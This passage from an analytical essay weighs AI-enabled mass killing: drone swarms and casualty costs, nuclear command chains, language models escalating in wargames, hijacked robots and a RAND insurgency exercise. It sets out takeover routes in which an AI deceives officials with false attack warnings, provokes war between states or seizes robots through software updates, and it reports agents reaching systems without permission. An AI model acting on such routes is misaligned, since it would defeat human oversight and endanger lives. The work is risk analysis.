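An AI whose goal is power rather than human extinction could keep the people it needs and still kill on a vast scale. Cotra agrees that a takeover would not have to wait for self-sufficiency. If 50 million people were enough to keep an AI running, they would make up less than 1 per cent of humanity. This calculation is rough, because those workers would also need farmers and doctors, and might stop working if they learned what was happening to everyone else. But it shows that an AI's dependence on human workers gives it much more reason to spare the few million it needs than to spare the other 8 billion people.

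The argument applies even less to a minority whose government wants to kill it and can rely on everyone else's work. Automation would still raise the share of the population that the government could do without. Binder expects a fully automated economy to make weapons without any defence workers, and he compares it to an oil-funded state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A ruler with such an economy could kill most of the country's farmers, miners and factory workers and still supply the army.

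## Could swarms of small autonomous drones become weapons of mass destruction?

A ruler who could supply an army without the help of most of the population would still need soldiers willing to attack those people. Small armed drones might reduce the number of soldiers required, and factories already make such drones by the million. But to kill as many people as a nuclear weapon in a short time, large numbers of drones would have to find and attack victims without a pilot for each one.

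### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

*Slaughterbots* is a short film that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, released in November 2017 during UN talks on autonomous weapons. The boss of a fictional arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises a person's face, flies to them and kills them. The company claims that $25 million worth of these drones could wipe out half a city. The drones soon fall into the hands of terrorists, and attackers use them to kill politicians and activists. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind the film, appears at the end to ask viewers to help stop such weapons. By the end of 2018 people had watched it more than 70 million times, according to Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

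Paul Scharre, who had helped write the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, published a critique of the film within weeks. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an extract on his think tank's website, calls the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions about how people would use it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes. These were that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments couldn't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to launch large, coordinated attacks with them. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

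Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to him point by point. Russell repeated the central argument in a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*. Computer scientists call a service scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Google, for example, answers billions of searches without employing billions of people. Russell argues that autonomy makes killing scalable too, because if nobody has to supervise each attack, a buyer can acquire a couple of hundred thousand drones instead of a handful and use them against a whole city or ethnic group.

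In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre argued that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, which he thought depended as much on politics and how institutions react as on engineering. That seems right, particularly about production and theft. An engineer who works out that a factory could make a million drones still can't tell whether a government will order them or guard them properly. Nearly nine years later, there is some evidence about both.

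### Governments did start mass production

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 or 9 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, in 2026. According to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), his figure leaves out bombers and interceptors, of which Ukraine makes even more. That would put the total well above Zelensky's, so both numbers are best read as rough claims by people with a reason to sound confident.

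Purchasing figures show a similar trend. Ukraine's defence ministry says that so far in 2026 it has ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and received almost 3.7 times as many. The Kyiv Independent's headline, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), describes this as a rise in production, but the ministry was counting its purchases.

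This growth has made one of the main arguments against the film out of date. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI that they shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that armed forces could obtain enough autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe within about a decade. They cited a 2019 estimate that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the following ten years, though they also warned that a state facing an equally strong enemy might expand production quickly. At the rate Zelensky claims, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones of all kinds in under two hours. The comparison isn't exact, since a small battlefield drone is much simpler than a large military aircraft, but small drones are the kind that matter for the film.

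Scharre can still reply that Ukraine is making drones to fight an invading army, not as weapons of mass destruction. That is an important difference between Ukraine and the government in the film, but a government that already had millions of drones for a war would not need to mass-produce any more before turning them on civilians. The drones that kill civilians in Sudan are ordinary weapons of war.

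It is harder to say how many drones an attacker would need. In a 2021 article, Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, calculated that 39,000 armed drones could do as much harm as the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Ukraine makes that many in about a day and a half. However, Kallenborn seems to assume that every drone works and kills one person. The calculation also uses a low death toll for Nagasaki. Maas and colleagues put the toll at 74,000 or more, which would require nearly twice as many drones.

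The war in Ukraine shows that it is unrealistic to expect one death per drone. If Ukraine used 10 million drones a year and even a tenth of them each killed someone, they would kill a million people a year, far more than Ukraine claims. Many of its drones only watch the enemy, and others are aimed at vehicles or never arrive. Soldiers are also much harder to kill than most civilians, because they spread out, dig in and shoot back. The success rate against an undefended town might therefore be much higher, though not necessarily close to 100 per cent.

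### What jammers and nets can do

Scharre called the film's claim that people couldn't defend themselves a "farce". According to Mind Matters, he pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

He was right that defences would appear. Ukraine, for example, now makes interceptor drones to destroy Russian ones. But drones remain important. Firsov says that Russian assault groups, which once had dozens of soldiers, now often have only a few, partly because Ukrainian drones watch and attack anything that moves. Russia's jammers and trained gunners presumably save many of its soldiers, but its army has still had to change how it fights.

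Civilians usually have much less protection. A net over a window may save the people behind it, but they still have to go out for food and water. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Kallenborn suggests that states might hang nets everywhere if such weapons became common. A rich city at peace could perhaps do that, but the people of El Fasher could not have bought the nets during the siege. The government most likely to attack a minority with drones would probably not put up nets to protect it.

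Losses to jamming are also a poor guide to how autonomous drones would perform, because a drone that needs no pilot can do without the radio link that a jammer cuts. Kallenborn points out in the podcast with Russell that jamming gives armed forces a reason to make drones more autonomous. It may protect people today while making the weapon in the film more likely. Jamming would still have some use against autonomous drones that coordinate with one another, because they have to communicate and defenders can try to disrupt that.

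An estimate by Aguirre, which Maas and colleagues discuss, shows how much the loss rate matters. He supposed that each drone cost $100 and half of them succeeded. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones costing $20 million, which he doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. If defences stopped 95 per cent of the drones instead of half, the attacker would need 2 million drones and $400 million. A country could still afford that, but it is hard to think of a terrorist group that could, or that could hide 2 million drones while preparing to use them.

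### Could terrorists launch thousands of drones?

Defences and secrecy make the second half of the film's plot, in which terrorists get the weapons, less plausible. Scharre doubted that terrorists would obtain military autonomous weapons and use them on a huge scale. He did think they could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nothing could prevent it.

The record so far supports him on scale. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent only ten crude drones against a Russian base. Russia said it had defeated them and a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn notes that both had strong reasons to exaggerate. An attacker using 39,000 drones would have to buy, store, charge and move each one, and Maas and colleagues think it would be hard to prepare such an attack without anyone noticing.

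The software may be less of an obstacle. In 2016, the US military released 103 small drones that flew together and made decisions as a group. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed the swarm with commercial parts. Kallenborn sees this as a sign that many countries will acquire the technology. But he also thinks groups with few resources would find it particularly difficult to make drones work together, and that using them on a battlefield would take serious testing. Terrorists who didn't care whom they killed might skip some of the tests, but they would still need drones that didn't get lost or crash into each other.

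Scharre's assumption about theft has held up less well, because armed groups don't always have to steal weapons. Kallenborn asks why autonomous drones would not spread to unstable regions as the AK-47 rifle did. Foreign governments gave away a great many of those rifles. States still control some of the trade in drones. Ukraine, for instance, first licensed the export of finished combat drones, to the US Army, only in July 2026. But such controls work only when the exporting government doesn't want an armed group to have the weapons.

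The terrorists are therefore the least plausible part of the film. A government, or a large force like the RSF with a foreign sponsor, could assemble far more drones than a secret cell and would not have to hide them.

### How many people would a swarm still need?

Kallenborn distinguishes a swarm from drones *en masse*. Drones in a swarm exchange information and change what they do in response, without waiting for a person. Drones *en masse* are large numbers of drones that people direct separately or program entirely in advance. The distinction matters when judging how advanced the technology is. In his 2021 article, he says China held the record for flying the most drones at once, 3,051, but that they were pre-programmed. The flight showed that thousands of drones can fly together, which is much easier than finding thousands of people who are trying to hide.

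In Ukraine, pilots still do much of the flying, but the news outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI swarms, so the number of people per drone will probably fall further.

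A hypothetical example shows how much labour autonomy could save. Suppose an attacker wants to launch 10,000 drones in a day, and a pilot flying one at a time can fly 20 that day. The attack needs 500 pilots. If each pilot can direct ten drones at once, it needs 50, and if the drones are fully autonomous, it needs none. But suppose that, however good the software is, the attack also needs one person for every 100 drones to charge, move and launch them. Adding those 100 people brings the total to 600 with one drone per pilot, 150 with ten, and 100 with full autonomy.

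In this example, most of the saving comes before the drones are fully autonomous. Russell's comparison with Google works well for the decision to attack, since software can be copied for almost nothing, but less well for the physical labour, because each drone has to be carried to its launch site. Machines could do this work too, but that would require the kind of automated supply that Ukraine has achieved only for the last few miles.

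Full autonomy would remove the pilots, who see the people they target on a screen. The remaining workers, such as someone who charges batteries in a warehouse, may never learn what the drones did. Their ignorance could matter more to a government planning a massacre than saving the cost of another 50 pilots.

There is a little evidence that armed forces are already using fully autonomous drones. Maas and colleagues cite a survey that had counted 49 deployed weapon systems capable of attacking targets without a human operator by 2017. Many such systems are stationary guns that defend ships or bases against missiles. They also cite a UN report which suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own, and they note that it is difficult to find out whether anyone has used drones this way in Ukraine. Activists at the Geneva talks in November 2026 said that drones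 able to strike independently had been used in a few cases but had not spread widely, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These activists want a treaty urgently, so they would have good reason to mention widespread use if they knew of it.

Russell mentions a company that advertised a drone with autonomous attack and face recognition, but an advertisement doesn't show that these features work reliably or that a buyer has switched them on. Inspecting the drone might not help much either, because autonomy exists mainly in code, as Kallenborn warns.

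### Is "weapon of mass destruction" the right name?

Kallenborn agrees with Russell that some drone swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but he limits this to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous. His reasons are that owners can add drones until a swarm passes any threshold for mass harm, and that the drones can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

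Kallenborn has no agreed definition of a weapon of mass destruction to apply. One researcher found 20 in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, which gives no guidance about new ones, and others go by the amount of destruction, which might include a hijacked airliner. In 1946 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition that also covers future weapons as destructive as the atomic bomb or the others it names. Kallenborn thinks this is also too loose, because attackers have used some poisons to kill one person at a time.

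One objection to his first reason is that any weapon can pass a threshold if an attacker has enough of it. A million rifles could kill more people than the bomb at Nagasaki did. Kallenborn could answer that a million rifles need a million people to fire them, while a swarm does not need a person for each drone. That is a good answer only if the swarm is autonomous in practice. Ukraine's millions of piloted drones are closer to the rifles because they still need people to operate them.

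His second reason implies that swarms might no longer belong in his category if engineers made them much better at recognising soldiers, because they would no longer be indiscriminate. Yet in a mass killing, that improvement could be as dangerous as poor accuracy, since it could help a government that wanted to kill one ethnic group and spare its neighbours. Russell's argument doesn't have this problem, because he is worried about people who attack civilians deliberately.

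Errors seem unlikely to cause mass destruction unless they spread from drone to drone. Kallenborn gives the example of a weapon that hits the wrong target 0.1 per cent of the time. A swarm of 10,000 such drones, each attacking once, would make about ten mistakes. These would be terrible for the victims, but armies make worse mistakes with ordinary bombs. The greater danger is that one drone might misidentify a crowd and pass the mistake on to the rest.

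Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid states to place such weapons in orbit or on the ocean floor, but neither treaty defines the term, and neither location is one where a government would keep drones for killing civilians. The political effect might be larger. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 per cent of Americans wanted their country to get involved militarily in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if Syria's government used chemical weapons on its people. But people had feared chemical weapons for a century, and the poll doesn't show that they would react the same way to drones just because drones had the same label.

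Kallenborn also doubts that swarms could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A threat deters only if the enemy believes the attack would get through, and there are many more ways to stop a drone than a nuclear missile. Governments might therefore want swarms in addition to nuclear weapons, mostly for use against people who can't defend themselves.

### From one city to a global catastrophe

Even a swarm as deadly as an atomic bomb would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for one at a million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. They conclude that drone swarms probably could not reach it in the near future, even though it is a tenth of the 10 million deaths in one of the proposals that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

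Part of their case is a cost comparison between Aguirre's $40 million for 100,000 deaths and nuclear weapons, such as a North Korean warhead at an estimated $18 million to $53 million. A warhead could kill more than 100,000 people in a large city, so states that already have nuclear weapons would gain little from swarms. But the authors admit that the difference is not dramatic. A state without nuclear weapons also can't buy a warhead at that price. It would first need fissile material, which other countries watch closely, while drones use much more ordinary parts.

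On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take 2 million drones and cost $400 million. Neither figure is beyond a government that can make 10 million drones a year, so the difficulty of producing enough drones is a much weaker objection than it was when the chapter appeared. Distance is still a serious obstacle, because small drones have short ranges and drones that can fly further are larger and more expensive. An attacker would have to get hundreds of thousands of them close to cities in several parts of the world, and Ukraine's factories do not show that anyone could do this. Governments would also start shooting the drones down after the first attack.

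A government that attacked people in its own territory would avoid most of these difficulties, because it would control the roads and airspace and could keep sending drones for months. If all the victims lived in one region, the attack would not meet the chapter's threshold, but 50,000 deaths would be enough for Valentino's definition of a mass killing. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide in a single sentence, as cases that need more research. Given how drone production has changed since then, these look like the cases where swarms would make the most difference.

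### What the law forbids

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a government that used a swarm for mass killing would be committing a crime. The dispute is about whether states should also have to limit the weapons themselves before anyone uses them this way.

States could have started negotiating such limits at the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Instead, they gave the experts a new two-year mandate to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

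Russia did the most to prevent a stronger result. Its objection to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, forced delegates into informal talks, and it later demanded changes to unrelated passages, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single delegation can block a decision.

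The United States and Israel also oppose binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Washington wanted to allow five years for any negotiations. But diplomats at the talks told The Guardian that the Americans were looking for a compromise while the Russians were stalling. In September, however, both the United States and Russia had helped remove from the draft a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports.

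A larger group of some 100 states favoured a treaty with binding rules, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at once. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked for a binding protocol within a year. RBC-Ukraine lists China and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, while Britain, Germany and Japan preferred a non-binding agreement.

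The Red Cross also wants a treaty. Its legal chief, Cordula Droege, says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim is to set red lines. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the others. It would therefore ban the drones in *Slaughterbots* but could allow an autonomous gun that shoots down missiles.

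This seems a sensible place to draw the line, though it would leave a large gap. Piloted drones would stay legal, so a country could keep building millions of them and make them autonomous later by changing the software. Inspectors would struggle to detect the change. Kallenborn suggests adding drones to the UN's register of conventional arms, with a separate entry for those able to swarm. That would at least show who was buying unusually large numbers, if governments reported honestly.

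A government that had decided to massacre its own people would probably ignore any treaty, but its suppliers might not. The RSF buys or receives much of its equipment from abroad, and a clear rule against weapons that seek out and attack people would make it harder for a foreign government to defend sending such weapons.

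## Who can make nuclear weapons and networked machines act?

A government that sends a drone swarm against its own people already owns the drones, but an AI acting on its own starts with no weapons and has to get control of someone else's. The owners can give it authority over the weapons, as the American president does in *Colossus*. It can deceive the people who have that authority, as the computer in *WarGames* nearly does when it fills their screens with a false attack. Or it can seize the weapons without any authority, as the Entity does in *The Final Reckoning*. A small group that wanted to use AI to take over a country would have the same options.

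Seizing control of nuclear weapons is probably the hardest way to get them to fire, because no single person or computer is supposed to be able to launch them.

### How an order becomes a launch

Nuclear states want their weapons to fire whenever the leader orders it and never otherwise. Their methods vary and much about them is secret, but the outline of the American system is public. The president has sole authority to order a nuclear attack, as Erskine and Miller (2026) note in *Computer says, “war”*. He needs nobody's consent, but he can't launch anything himself. After he identifies himself with a code, officers in a command centre send out a coded order, and the crews who receive it check that it is genuine. At least two people have to take part in the launch.

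The codes prevent an impostor from giving the order, and the rule that two people must act prevents one officer from launching alone. Neither helps if the president gives a genuine order because he believes something false, such as that enemy missiles are on their way. An AI that wanted a nuclear war might therefore find it easier to mislead the president than to impersonate him.

An AI would also have to mislead other people. Maas and colleagues include radar operators and intelligence analysts among those who may contribute to a nuclear decision. These people can compare a warning with other evidence, which is a real obstacle to deception unless they all rely on the same software.

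Officers have good reason to be sceptical of alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects every real attack but also gives one false alarm every ten years, and that a real attack happens once in a thousand years. In a thousand years it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an officer who knew only that the alarm had sounded should think it about 99 per cent likely to be false. A machine that launched on the alarm alone would almost always start a war by mistake. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that an alarm from his country's warning system was false.

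### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union deliberately loosened these controls by building Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. According to Maas and colleagues, someone had to switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the arsenal at least partly automatically, although a few people still operated the system.

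The researchers Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz give a slightly different account in an analysis summarised in Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, saying that Perimeter could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator under certain conditions. If so, a person still made the final decision, unlike with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter also required several conditions to be met at once, so a single faulty sensor should not have set it off.

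Such a system arguably makes war less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain can wait and check a warning instead of firing before their own missiles are destroyed. But the decision might then fall to an officer in a bunker who has lost contact with his superiors and has few ways to find out what has happened.

Little is publicly known about Perimeter's current condition, but people still take the idea of an automated chain of command seriously. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why Russia needs one and the United States does not. A state that fears losing its leaders and most of its missiles in a first strike has more reason to automate than one that expects its submarines to survive.

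### What nuclear states have promised

Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Erskine and Miller, the United States, Britain and France did so in 2022 at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, 61 states supported a non-binding document with a similar commitment. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

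The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow AI to issue the warning, judge the enemy's intentions and draw up the options from which a president chooses. American planning guidance from 2024 goes further. According to Erskine and Miller, it commits the United States to involving people in every step essential to preparing the president's decision and carrying it out, so software alone should not put together the information the president receives.

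Erskine and Miller doubt that this is enough, because the people in the loop may be unable to understand or check the software's output. They also expect the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community to use different AI systems, which could leave a president with conflicting advice during a crisis. The conflict might be of some use, because two incompatible assessments of whether an attack was under way would at least show the president that one of them was wrong.

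Governments have done little since 2024 to make the promise more precise. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, which called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, and that these states objected that its vague wording could restrict military development.

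Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent's version would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but a remark in a television interview is weaker evidence of a commitment than an agreed text would be.

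Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) expected no major agreements. The three leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports their declaration without mentioning AI, although the three governments had reportedly been seeking an agreement on human control.

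In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the progress since 2024 modest. They say nuclear AI is a low priority for the Pentagon, which is concentrating on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. This makes the United States less likely to soon give an AI authority to launch. Deception is still a risk, because a false picture of an enemy attack could start with the intelligence analysis.

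The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Pravda.Ru mentions a proposal to keep launch systems physically separate from networks that run analytical AI. States would struggle to check that their rivals had done this, since satellites can photograph missile silos but not software.

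A government might also want to break its promise, because automation could make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read that Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. In one version, people would decide whether to carry out the threat, and in the other, an automated system would respond to any intervention.

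According to Fakti.bg, the automated threat made members of the public over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament about 9 per cent more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, and reading about a crisis is not much like being in one. Still, the result gives some support to Strangelove's theory that a threat works better if politicians cannot call it off out of fear. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government could get the same benefit by falsely claiming to have an automated system, which would at least leave the decision with people.

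### Six ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Maas and colleagues think military AI is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. Their chapter describes six ways military AI could make nuclear war more likely.

| Where AI comes in | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Launch decisions | An AI authorises a launch or chooses targets without human supervision, perhaps after a false alarm |
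| The pace of war | Leaders have less time to check information, or act rashly because they overestimate a rival's AI |
| Supporting systems | A fault in an electricity grid, intelligence network or weapons transport system affects nuclear command |
| Public and official information | Disinformation makes it harder for leaders to agree on what is happening and to calm a crisis |
| Attacks on command systems | AI helps attackers disrupt nuclear command, or a state mistakes an ordinary intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack |
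| The balance of forces | AI makes nuclear weapons easier to find, so a state is tempted to strike first |

Only the first of these lets a machine decide to launch, though an attack on a command system might also cause an unauthorised launch. In the rest, people give the order because they are rushed, misinformed or afraid of losing their weapons. This suggests that requiring a human to make the launch decision is necessary but would leave most of the danger in place.

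The risks can also make one another worse. For example, false information is more dangerous when leaders have only a few minutes to check it. Adding safety software may not help, because it can make the system harder to understand and encourage automation bias.

Erskine and Miller acknowledge that AI could make some nuclear relationships more stable, and they don't expect it to make whole arsenals vulnerable to a surprise attack in the foreseeable future. But a government that merely suspects its submarines have become easier to find may feel pressure to use their missiles early.

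The chapter describes "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two states. This is its most relevant part for scenarios in which an AI attempts mass killing. The chapter is about malicious people, but an AI could take the same role. It would not need launch authority in either country if it could convince each government that the other was about to attack. That is more plausible than seizing two arsenals, but the AI would have to deceive both governments at about the same time, and either could ruin the plan by calling the other.

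### Language models as national leaders

If leaders consult AI in a crisis, the quality of its advice could matter as much as who controls the weapons. Researchers have studied this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders themselves.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each command a fictional nuclear superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, or about 16 each.

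On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a planned action and chose an actual one, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent saw the resulting action but wasn't told it was accidental.

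No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but happened. Payne concludes that the "nuclear taboo", the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, did not restrain the models.

Deadlines also made a large difference. Against the other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33 per cent of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. A model that seems passive in one test may therefore use nuclear weapons in another, which makes it hard to certify any model as a safe adviser.

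The experiment is a poorer guide to a real crisis. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so a model playing to win had little reason to back down. A real leader might save his country by backing down. All the players were language models, so the games can't show whether people would have been more restrained. The rules also allowed models to announce one thing and do another, so their bluffs are weak evidence that a model would deceive the leader it was advising.

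Payne ran all the games in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Earlier studies also found that models tend to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models chose from 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. The paper cites another comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

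Only one of these earlier experiments seems to have compared models directly with people. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models were significantly more aggressive. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. Such a model could be dangerous as an adviser even if it had no goal of starting a war and controlled no weapons, because a hurried leader might never hear the case for backing down.

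### Are millions of robots one software update away?

A nuclear launch requires several people to act, but a manufacturer can change how a warehouse robot behaves by sending it new software. The paper by Vermeer and colleagues bases its warning about hijacked robots on this. Companies that build and sell such machines routinely have the authority to change how they work, so an AI might gain control of many of them by deceiving one company or running its software.

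The paper counts self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots together and projects that they will far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US government. That total is a poor guide to the size of a hostile army, because most warehouse robots can't climb stairs or pick up a weapon, and people can switch off a household robot if they notice in time that something is wrong.

The catastrophic version of the scenario therefore depends on far more capable robots and on an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Many robots would also need to share a weakness or a supplier, since a fault in one company's machines would not give anyone control of the rest. According to the paper, experts disagree about when such an AI might exist, and the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings.

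They think existing security practices for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines and installations controlled by networked software, could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. They also want governments to set minimum security standards and consider banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. But such bans could hurt a country's robot industry, as they expect most rules would. They worry that the United States could become dependent on Chinese manufacturers, many of which already lead the market for humanoid robots.

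The damage from a successful attack could also be unusually hard to repair. If robots had taken over much of the maintenance work and everyone was afraid to switch them back on, there might not be enough trained people to restore services. A country that automates to save labour may therefore want to keep some of its human repair crews.

### How RAND's players responded to a robot insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran RAND's two-hour Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

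The story begins after a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, launched the attack without human control. They have spread through systems around the world and started taking over factories, but they don't communicate and nobody knows their goals.

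Players in all four sessions questioned whether the government could shut down machines on a large scale. They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous ones, but didn't know which those were or how to do it. The government would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, including some abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a software command. Players in two sessions worried about how such switches might affect security and civil rights.

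The other main problem was deciding whom to blame. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and call for a forceful response, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to stop the AI from spreading. The government could hardly do both, and a wrong guess might start a war with a country whose help it needed. An AI could therefore benefit from the confusion without controlling any nuclear weapons.

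The two countries later agreed, in September 2026, to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement addresses part of the problem that the players faced, but better communication would help only if each side believed the other's denials.

The exercise shows how people respond after such an attack but doesn't measure how likely one is, because RAND wrote the deaths and the spread of the AI agents into the scenario and the players had to accept them. It is also limited as evidence about officials, because only 17 of the 50 participants had served in government. The other 33 were analysts, and one session included only one current or former official. The doubts about shutting down machines are still useful, because officials can investigate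 them now without first deciding how likely a robot insurgency is.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about weapons

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training reached external computer systems without permission, which makes some earlier reassurance look dated. About 50 experts who met in July 2025 to discuss AI and computer security thought AI had so far changed attackers' methods only gradually, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They thought agents were still unreliable on long tasks, but warned that even short periods of autonomy could cause trouble.

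The incidents support that warning, but they don't show that an AI could seize weapons. An AI that broke into a company's computers would still need a valid launch order and two officers willing to carry it out. It may not even keep control of the computers, because the company can disconnect them once it discovers the intrusion. To take over, an AI would have to keep control while people were trying to remove it.

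The incidents are more relevant to robots and vehicles that accept commands over a network, because an intruder may need fewer people's cooperation to make them act. Military drones fall in between, and how hard they would be to seize depends on the model and the armed force using it. An intruder might be able to read a drone's maintenance records without being able to steer it, or steer it without being able to fire its weapon.

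## How many people did past mass killings need, and how often did people refuse?

An AI that can't fire weapons itself has to find people who will, and so does a small group that wants to use AI to kill. Two genocides give some idea of how many people that takes, and the organisers of both found enough helpers. During the Holocaust, German officials used trains and gas chambers to kill Jews from across Europe. In Rwanda in 1994, many of the killers had only machetes or clubs.

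### The officials behind the Holocaust

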